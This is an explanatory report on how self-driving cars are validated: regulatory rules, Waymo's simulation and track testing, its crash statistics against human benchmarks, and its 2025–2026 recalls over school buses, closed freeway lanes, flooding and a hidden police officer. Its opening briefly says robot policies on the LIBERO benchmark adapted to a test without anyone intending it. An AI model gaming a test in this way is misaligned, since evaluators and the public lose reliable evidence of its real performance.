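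Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, but a driving program can adapt to a test without anyone intending it, as robot policies did on LIBERO. Road tests and varied track tests help in both cases. Under the EU regulation, the authority picks the combinations of speed, target and road shape for the track tests. However, road tests are better for checking emissions than safety. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so one drive can reveal a large excess, but a car that crashes once in 100,000 miles will almost certainly complete an hour-long drive without crashing.

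### Objections to the rules

Critics can object that makers validate their own simulators. Under the EU regulation, the maker chooses the measurements, validation scenarios and tolerance. The authority can run its own physical tests of the simulator but doesn't have to, and it isn't allowed to replace the maker's judgement of the simulation staff with its own.

The rules are partly justified because the maker knows its simulator best and the authority still has to carry out or witness physical tests of the vehicle. But these tests offer the least protection in situations too dangerous or complex to stage, where simulation is most useful. An authority could make the validation more convincing by choosing some track tests itself and asking for the simulator's predictions beforehand, so that the maker could not adjust the simulator to fit the results.

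Makers can prepare for the situations on a fixed scenario list and neglect the rest. The EU list includes roadworks marked with cones and officers directing traffic, but not an emergency scene with heavy smoke and no cones, like the one a Zoox robotaxi drove into. The list is only a minimum. Makers must also identify other foreseeable dangers in the conditions where their vehicles will operate, and the authority can add tests. These measures help only if someone thinks of the danger, so the regulation also requires makers to report within a month if they have had to change a vehicle because of a newly discovered danger.

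The UN rules leave even more to judgement. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports their focus on performance rather than detailed requirements, which would be hard to write for such different vehicles. But without common thresholds, one country might accept a simulator that another would reject, and under the 1958 treaty both would have to accept the resulting approval. A guidance document is meant to make decisions more consistent. The forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), about two months after the regulation could take effect.

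In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. Monitoring vehicles in use could provide some of that validation. Each year, makers approved under the EU regulation must report safety problems per hour or kilometre and show that the vehicle's record is consistent with the safety assessed before its release. The failure rate predicted before release can therefore be tested against the vehicle's record. But the reports go to authorities and the European Commission, so outside researchers could check the predictions only if someone published the figures.

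## Waymo's test programme and its crash record

Waymo has published papers on how it tests its robotaxis and regularly reports their miles and crashes, so outsiders can compare the tests with the crash record. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company combines several methods because it believes neither simulation nor driving alone can show that a car is ready to drive without a person at the wheel.

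One of these methods, simulated deployment, estimates how often cars running a new version of the software would crash. Waymo can run the software on recordings of earlier trips, or it can send out a real car with an operator and simulate only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what its software would have done if the operator hadn't taken over. The simulator gives the software the car's position and speed from just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. It then works out where the car would have gone and checks whether that path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. For example, if the software would have braked where the operator kept going, the recorded car behind also keeps going and passes through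 the simulated Waymo. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo simulates that driver too. The estimated crash rate therefore depends partly on a model of human behaviour, as it does at Mcity.

### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that somebody else causes, for example by running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before its driverless launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests included more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% involving a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest another vehicle.

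Most scenarios begin on a closed course. Staff drive past each other at a safe distance, or send a mannequin into the road, while an instrumented car records the scene. The simulator can then change the positions or speeds of the other road users to turn a harmless encounter into an emergency. When a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one with a tram, the simulator generates the sensor data as well.

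Waymo compares the software with a model called NIEON, which stands for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. The model's response time is

$$t = a + b\,r$$

where *r* is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and *a* and *b* come from recordings of human drivers. The model therefore reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, and it uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then gives the model the best of the three results. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

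The software passed the test, which requires it to have no more collisions than the model, and no more that are likely to cause serious injury, in each of 35 groups of scenarios. Good results with cyclists therefore can't make up for bad ones with drivers who cut across the car's path.

Passing Waymo's test doesn't predict a crash rate because its scenarios, unlike Mcity's, aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. The test also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. The collision count excludes cases where the Waymo is hit while stationary, or is hit only on the rear while moving. It also excludes cases where the Waymo swerves to avoid one vehicle and is then hit by another.

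Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software to check the simulator. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car has to be level with or ahead of the real one. A simulator can therefore pass if it is too pessimistic, but not if it is too optimistic. However, the track runs use soft targets, such as mannequins, that the car can hit without harm, so the runs are weak evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve another vehicle.

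Waymo also checked how complete its collection of scenarios was. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers and in which someone else had created the danger. The collection, built from crash databases, earlier tests and expert analysis, didn't cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the existing scenarios didn't include. Waymo then added the missing scenarios.

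The release decision also involves judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. It braked early and hard, while the previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the software still met the criterion.

### When the staged emergency doesn't happen

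Waymo also tried driver-assistance tests from NHTSA and Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. In one test, a child mannequin comes out from behind two parked cars. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues report in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* that the Waymo car detected the mannequin before it went behind the parked cars, so the Waymo car slowed down and there was no emergency to test.

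The team added two more vehicles and blocked the gaps underneath. They also covered the signs on the track and deleted part of an intersection from the car's map because the car kept slowing down for it. In another test, they had a vehicle cut in at 3 metres instead of 7.5. The car avoided contact in every run.

These runs are evidence of cautious driving, but they couldn't rank Waymo against another robotaxi that also avoids every dummy. Schnelle and colleagues, who work for Waymo, conclude that testers can't apply such tests unchanged to driverless cars. Waymo has an interest in how others rate its cars, but the difficulty they describe is real, because a car with an altered map is not quite the same as the car that carries passengers.

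### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's software on reconstructions of 72 of the fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler is part of the area where Waymo started its driverless taxi service. The researchers replaced one human driver at a time with the software. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver who had made the first dangerous move (the initiator), and in 39 it replaced a driver who had to react (the responder).

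| Role of the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three simulations with a similar outcome, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The software avoided every crash in the initiator's role largely because of how Waymo designed it. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that it did so by obeying traffic rules and signals, giving way and choosing safe gaps. For example, software that never runs a red light can't repeat a crash that someone caused by running one. The simulations can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because a person initiated every crash in the collection.

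The responder results are more informative but less certain. If the 39 cases are a sample of the crashes that Waymo's cars might face, the 95% interval for the share avoided runs from 67% to 91%. Each simulation also used only one set of speeds and reactions, though others were plausible. In a replay, the other driver normally repeats the original movements. That is reasonable for a driver who never looked up, but an alert driver might have braked on seeing the Waymo slow down, or swerved into its escape route.

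A later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, simulated the NIEON model in the same crashes, excluding those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The car faced a conflict in 16 of the remaining simulations. In those 16, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%. The software left less than half as much risk as the model and did better in every case. Because the model starts at the Waymo's own speed and position, the comparison measures only the emergency reaction, not the careful driving beforehand.

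### The record through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The table compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human estimate | Difference |
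|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury crashes, front to rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 9 | 65 | −86% |

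The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those estimated for human drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison using a different method. They started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies and other developers had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing cases such as scrapes in car parks and crashes under manual control, they had 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

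Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though this second difference is not quite statistically significant.

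### How the human benchmark is built

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven few or no driverless miles. They also count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count only its own cars, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison.

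Crash rates vary within a city. Suppose people drive 20% of their miles downtown, where there are 6 crashes per million miles, and 80% in suburbs, where there is 1. The city's overall rate is then 2. If a robotaxi company drives 70% of its miles downtown, human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of 4.5. Waymo weights human crash rates this way, using real crash counts and mileage for small areas on the map.

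People also fail to report many crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo corrects the human rate for injury crashes:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{police-reported rate}}{1-0.32}$$

Waymo's correction raises the human rate by 47%. Teoh and colleagues removed robotaxi incidents that a person would probably not have reported, and left the human rate unadjusted. Applying Waymo's correction to their human rates helps explain why the two benchmarks differ. All figures in the table are injury crashes per million miles.

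| Area | Human rate, IIHS | With correction | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high. Much of that gap is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself during the study. Against the uncorrected IIHS rate, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would be 47% lower rather than 90% lower. The IIHS benchmark probably understates the danger of driving in the city centre, but the size of Waymo's advantage there depends on which benchmark is used.

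The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the correction can't have inflated those results.

Neither comparison accounts for time of day, because the human mileage data doesn't include it. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than humans do, when crash rates are higher, the comparisons are somewhat unfair to Waymo.

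### Objections and replies

Electrek stresses that IIHS compared Waymo with an average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison useful, but point out that beating this average doesn't make a robotaxi safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 90% below those for people driving the newest cars. The study accounts for the effect of old cars, but not of drunk drivers. The best available evidence comparing Waymo with an attentive driver is still the NIEON simulation.

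Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. About 81% of the crashes with empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied ones. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

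A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without being part of it, for example if it stops in a lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it. Waymo includes crashes in which someone hits its stopped car, but its benchmark comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches a Waymo. Police data also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so the comparison is consistent, but neither count includes this kind of harm.

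Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). The results therefore don't apply to rural roads or snow. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president likewise concluded only that the cars are safer on "a limited scale".

Outsiders also depend on Waymo for mileage data. No national rule requires robotaxi companies to report mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies publish little or no mileage data. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location. They add that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

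### How closely the tests match the record

The Chandler simulations and the comparison with NIEON both suggested that Waymo's cars would have fewer collisions than human drivers, and the cars do. This is good evidence that the tests predicted the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence that they can be used to distinguish a safe release from an unsafe one. Waymo puts only approved software on the road without a driver, so the versions that failed have no driverless crash record.

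The tests didn't establish the size of the effect. The software avoided 82% of responder crashes in Chandler, which matches the 82% reduction in injury crashes only by coincidence. The Chandler figure covers only fatal crashes that someone else started. A closer comparison uses the combined results for the initiator and responder roles, in which the software avoided 84 of 91 crashes, or 92%. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injury or death in the Phoenix area, but that figure is based on about one such crash where human drivers would have had nine or ten. With one more crash, the reduction would be 79%. Scanlon and colleagues also warned against treating their simulations as a full estimate of the effect on safety.

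Simulated deployments predict a crash rate, which collision avoidance testing does not. A proper check of that prediction would compare the rate predicted for one release with that release's actual crash rate. Waymo's public record mostly pools all its releases. The company explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for reliable results, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. However, if the latest release were worse than earlier ones, the pooled record might not show it.

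The Chandler study was better at predicting which kind of crash would remain. The only crashes it left unchanged were hits from behind, and front-to-rear crashes have fallen least on real roads. A careful driver can do little about someone who fails to stop behind them. But the study replayed human crashes, so it did not predict failures caused by the software itself, such as those that led to Waymo's recalls.

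### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. The IIHS data allow a rough comparison with human drivers, who were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the death rate RAND used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study. Waymo had none, but the chance of that would be

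$$e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$$

even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to 6. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be

$$e^{-6}(1+6) \approx 0.017$$

and the chance of at most two would be 6%. The record would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash. Waymo's total of about three crashes with serious injury or death doesn't separate the two, and three fatal crashes or fewer would happen by chance 15% of the time. With twice the mileage, Waymo could have up to six fatal crashes and still show a lower rate than human drivers.

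## Waymo's recalls: school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash figures leave out failures that don't end in a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting on, but recall reports cover some of these. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA what goes wrong and how it will fix the problem. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall means a software update or new limits on where and when they drive. Five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 concern software that Waymo had already approved for driving without a person at the wheel.

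### Two features that clashed at the bus stop

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the side. Drivers have to stop and wait until the bus has finished loading. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA.

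Two parts of the software caused this together. An older feature keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the older feature then moved the car out of the way by driving past the bus. The older feature had not caused this before the August release.

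Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it too early. Waymo detected the event through field monitoring, its review of what its cars do in service, and engineers later identified it as the first known case. In October they investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November, after what the report calls "successful validation". The first cars received the fix 44 days after the first known event.

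Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault, with all the citations falling between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week that October, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of ordinary driving before the release would have had only about an 8% chance of producing a citation. The fault itself was more common, since not every violation leads to a citation.

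### What the Austin session can show

Many of the known violations come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of them happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

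Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But that can't explain the later violations, which brought the district's count to 24 by mid-January.

In early December the district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo a car park for further testing. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. His staff did whatever Waymo asked. Afterwards, Hafezizadeh said, "they had another two or three violations".

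Hafezizadeh did not say how the cars performed in the car park, so it is unclear whether they passed a staged test before failing on the street. Waymo may have been mainly collecting data, since recordings of seven kinds of bus would be useful for developing a later version of the software. If so, violations in the next few weeks don't show that the session gave a wrong result, because it was not meant to approve anything.

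Even a perfect result would not have ruled out regular failures on the road. If each car passed a bus every two minutes, four hours would give 240 passes. By the rule of three, that many passes without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.25%. If the fleet met a thousand stopped buses a week, that rate would mean about a dozen violations a week. The passes also would not be independent, since they all took place on the same tarmac with the same seven buses.

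The fix may also have been too narrow. The recall report describes cars that stop or slow down and then move off too early, but Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop. The November release included other improvements around school buses, but the report doesn't specify them or explain what the validation covered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to the problem.

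### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was loading children on the opposite side of a street in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, where people advise cars that can't resolve a situation themselves. A worker in Michigan answered "No". The car drove on, although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, including one who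 had been behind the Waymo and passed after it moved.

In this case the car did the difficult part correctly by stopping, and its software identified the right question. A test in a car park would have counted the stop as a success unless it also included the remote service, with workers answering under normal conditions and unaware that the bus was part of a test. In December, more than a month before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around school buses.

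The board's preliminary report, from March 2026, doesn't establish the probable cause. It also covers the other Austin incidents, and one wrong answer isn't enough to determine how many of those involved a remote worker.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had fixed the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

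Both statements can be true. Austin recorded five more violations between late November and mid-January, or nearly three a month. At that pace, there would have been about a dozen more in the four or five months of school between the end of March and early November, so having none would be very unlikely by chance. If Waymo's statement is correct, something it changed after the recall probably worked, unless its cars now meet fewer school buses or people report fewer of the violations. Even then, the improvement came months after Waymo had declared the remedy complete.

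### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first closed-lane events in Waymo's recall happened in Phoenix the following April. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures.

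On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his robotaxi sped up in a construction zone and he expected to die.

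Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

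*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the filing for the next recall lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway. Waymo then changed its cars' permitted operating conditions to keep them away from closed lanes, but only three days later, on 9 November, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

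California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day, but it is still testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

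Waymo filed the new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. It applies to the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems and involves a wider problem than the June recall, which applied only to the fifth. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The cars are staying off freeways while Waymo works on a permanent fix.

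More than three months passed between the return to freeways in June and the first event in the new recall. If no car entered a closed lane during that time, the fix must have looked successful. The number of cars that pass a closure safely is weak evidence that the fix works, because they all run much the same software. A layout that confuses one car will probably confuse the next, as on 5 November, when three cars entered the same closure. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of different closures. If the software misreads one layout in ten, there is still a 12% chance that it will read 20 different closures in a row correctly, even if a hundred cars drive past each one.

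### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and warns that a car can lose control in such water. On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions were evidently not enough.

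The last recall concerns a police officer directing traffic. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped correctly at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that appeared from behind the traffic. Waymo found that the software did not retain the officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this recall also covers all 4,488 cars.

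### Which tests could have shown these failures

Each of these failures could have appeared in a simulator or on a track, if someone had thought to set up the right situation.

| Failure | Type | In a simulator | On a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops for a school bus, then drives on | Interaction between features | Yes, if the run lasts until the stop arm folds in | Yes, but only with many repetitions |
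| Remote worker gives the wrong answer | People's signals, read by another person | No | Only if remote workers take part unawares |
| Car forgets the instruction of a hidden officer | People's signals | Yes | Yes, with a person and a passing lorry |
| Car tries to pass police holding back traffic | People's signals | Only if the simulated police react to the car | Yes, with a trained driver in the police car |
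| Car slows for deep water but doesn't stop | Rare road state | Yes, because the car had detected the water | Yes, on a flooded stretch |
| Car enters a closed freeway lane | Rare road state | For layouts that someone has modelled | For the few layouts that fit on the site |

Of the three faults, the school-bus one is best suited to a simulator. Waymo could take a recording in which one of its cars waits for a bus, run the new software from the moment the car stops, and check whether the car stays stopped. A scenario that ends when the car stops would miss the fault. The reason Waymo's tests missed the fault isn't public. Its cars may have encountered few school buses on supervised drives, because Waymo must have tested the August release largely during the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

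Software with 50 features that affect driving has 1,225 pairs, and each pair might interact badly only in particular situations. No track team could stage all of those situations. A simulator can repeat a large collection of old scenarios after every software change, but it will catch a bad interaction only if the collection includes a situation that triggers it.

Police officers are harder to simulate than cones because they respond to what the car does. In a traffic break, California's highway patrol slows traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says he was confused the first time he saw one but stayed behind the police car. In the 6 November incident, the robotaxi moved briefly onto the shoulder before officers closed that gap too, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. If a simulator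 simply replayed an earlier traffic break, the recorded police car would keep weaving as before and let the robotaxi through, and the simulator might score that as progress.

In the flood case, by contrast, the car had already detected a possible hazard but did not decide to stop. A simulator can test that decision by giving the planning software the input that deep water lies ahead, without modeling how the water moves. Testing how well the sensors judge the water's depth would still require real water.

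The repeated freeway events suggest a fourth type of failure, a fix that was tested in too few situations. This is an inference, since Waymo has not published what it tested before the return in June, but it fits the events because the June fix concerned construction zones and the November recall also covers lanes closed by patrol vehicles. Developers can guard against this by holding back some closures from the engineers who write the fix, then testing the fix on those. New closures also appear every night, so Waymo could run each update in human-driven cars without letting it control them, and compare its decisions with the driver's. This would cover many more layouts than a track, and the software's wrong decisions would put nobody at risk.

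### Monitoring in use as a test

Waymo presents the recalls as a sign that its process works. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls them "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. The school-bus case partly supports this. Through its own monitoring, Waymo found an event that had brought no citation, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Its engineers traced the error to an interaction that would have been hard to spot in a few test drives. They found the cause and corrected it in 3,067 vehicles within two weeks, which would be impossible with as many human drivers.

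As a test, though, monitoring has weaknesses. It starts after the release, so it involves children at bus stops and crews on freeways who never agreed to take part. It also relies on someone noticing the car's errors. Hard braking shows up clearly in the car's own data, but a car that wrongly classifies a bus as finished loading may record nothing unusual. Austin's cameras provided an independent check that most cities lack. In Atlanta, reports depended on people who happened to see the car.

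The number of violations also has to be compared with the amount of driving near school buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. If Waymo's 24 happened in about half a year's worth of school traffic, they were 0.7% of the total. That would be better than human driving only if Waymo's cars made up more than 0.7% of the traffic past school buses. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the report doesn't include them. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car has met a stopped school bus, which would allow a proper comparison.

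Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. Based on Austin's numbers, the estimate would be right if about one in 1,450 vehicles passing a stopped bus there were a Waymo.

Waymo also reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, and no collisions from the school-bus fault. It adds that its pedestrian sensors kept working while its cars passed the buses, so a car that broke the law could still have braked for a child. That is a fair point, because passing a bus is less dangerous for a driver who is paying attention than for one who never saw it. But the numbers are too small to support much more, since 11 closed-lane events without a collision are compatible with a collision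 rate of almost one in four. The claim of no collisions also doesn't cover the recall involving the hidden officer, which followed a crash.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman mainly criticizes Waymo's validation. He asks why Waymo did not know or act if its cars had been passing school buses all along, and how the behaviour got through Waymo's checks if it was new. The recall report supports the second possibility, at least for the fault it describes. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, millions of safe miles are weaker evidence than they seem, because the cars drove them with different software. Waymo's published crash record is open to this objection because it mostly combines data from different software releases.

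An update that changes how the car predicts a bus's movements probably leaves most of its braking and steering unchanged, so miles driven before the update are still evidence of how the car handles ordinary traffic. Those miles provide almost no evidence about the new predictions or how they interact with older features.

Koopman also wants companies to have rules for when to stop driving. Waymo could have used the district's bus-tracking data to keep its cars away from buses, or put safety drivers in the cars during school hours. It imposed restrictions on the same day as the flood, and it has now stopped freeway rides twice. But it kept driving while it worked on the school bus fix, even though the district's lawyers, the bus cameras and NHTSA all gave reason in November to doubt that the fix was working.

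He also proposes a federal road test for dangerous violations, including failure to stop for school buses. He accepts that the test can't prove a car safe, but it would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to enforce. Waymo's cars would probably have passed a short version in September 2025, because they usually stopped. To catch the fault, examiners would have had to keep the stop arm out long after the car had stopped, and repeat the run with many buses.
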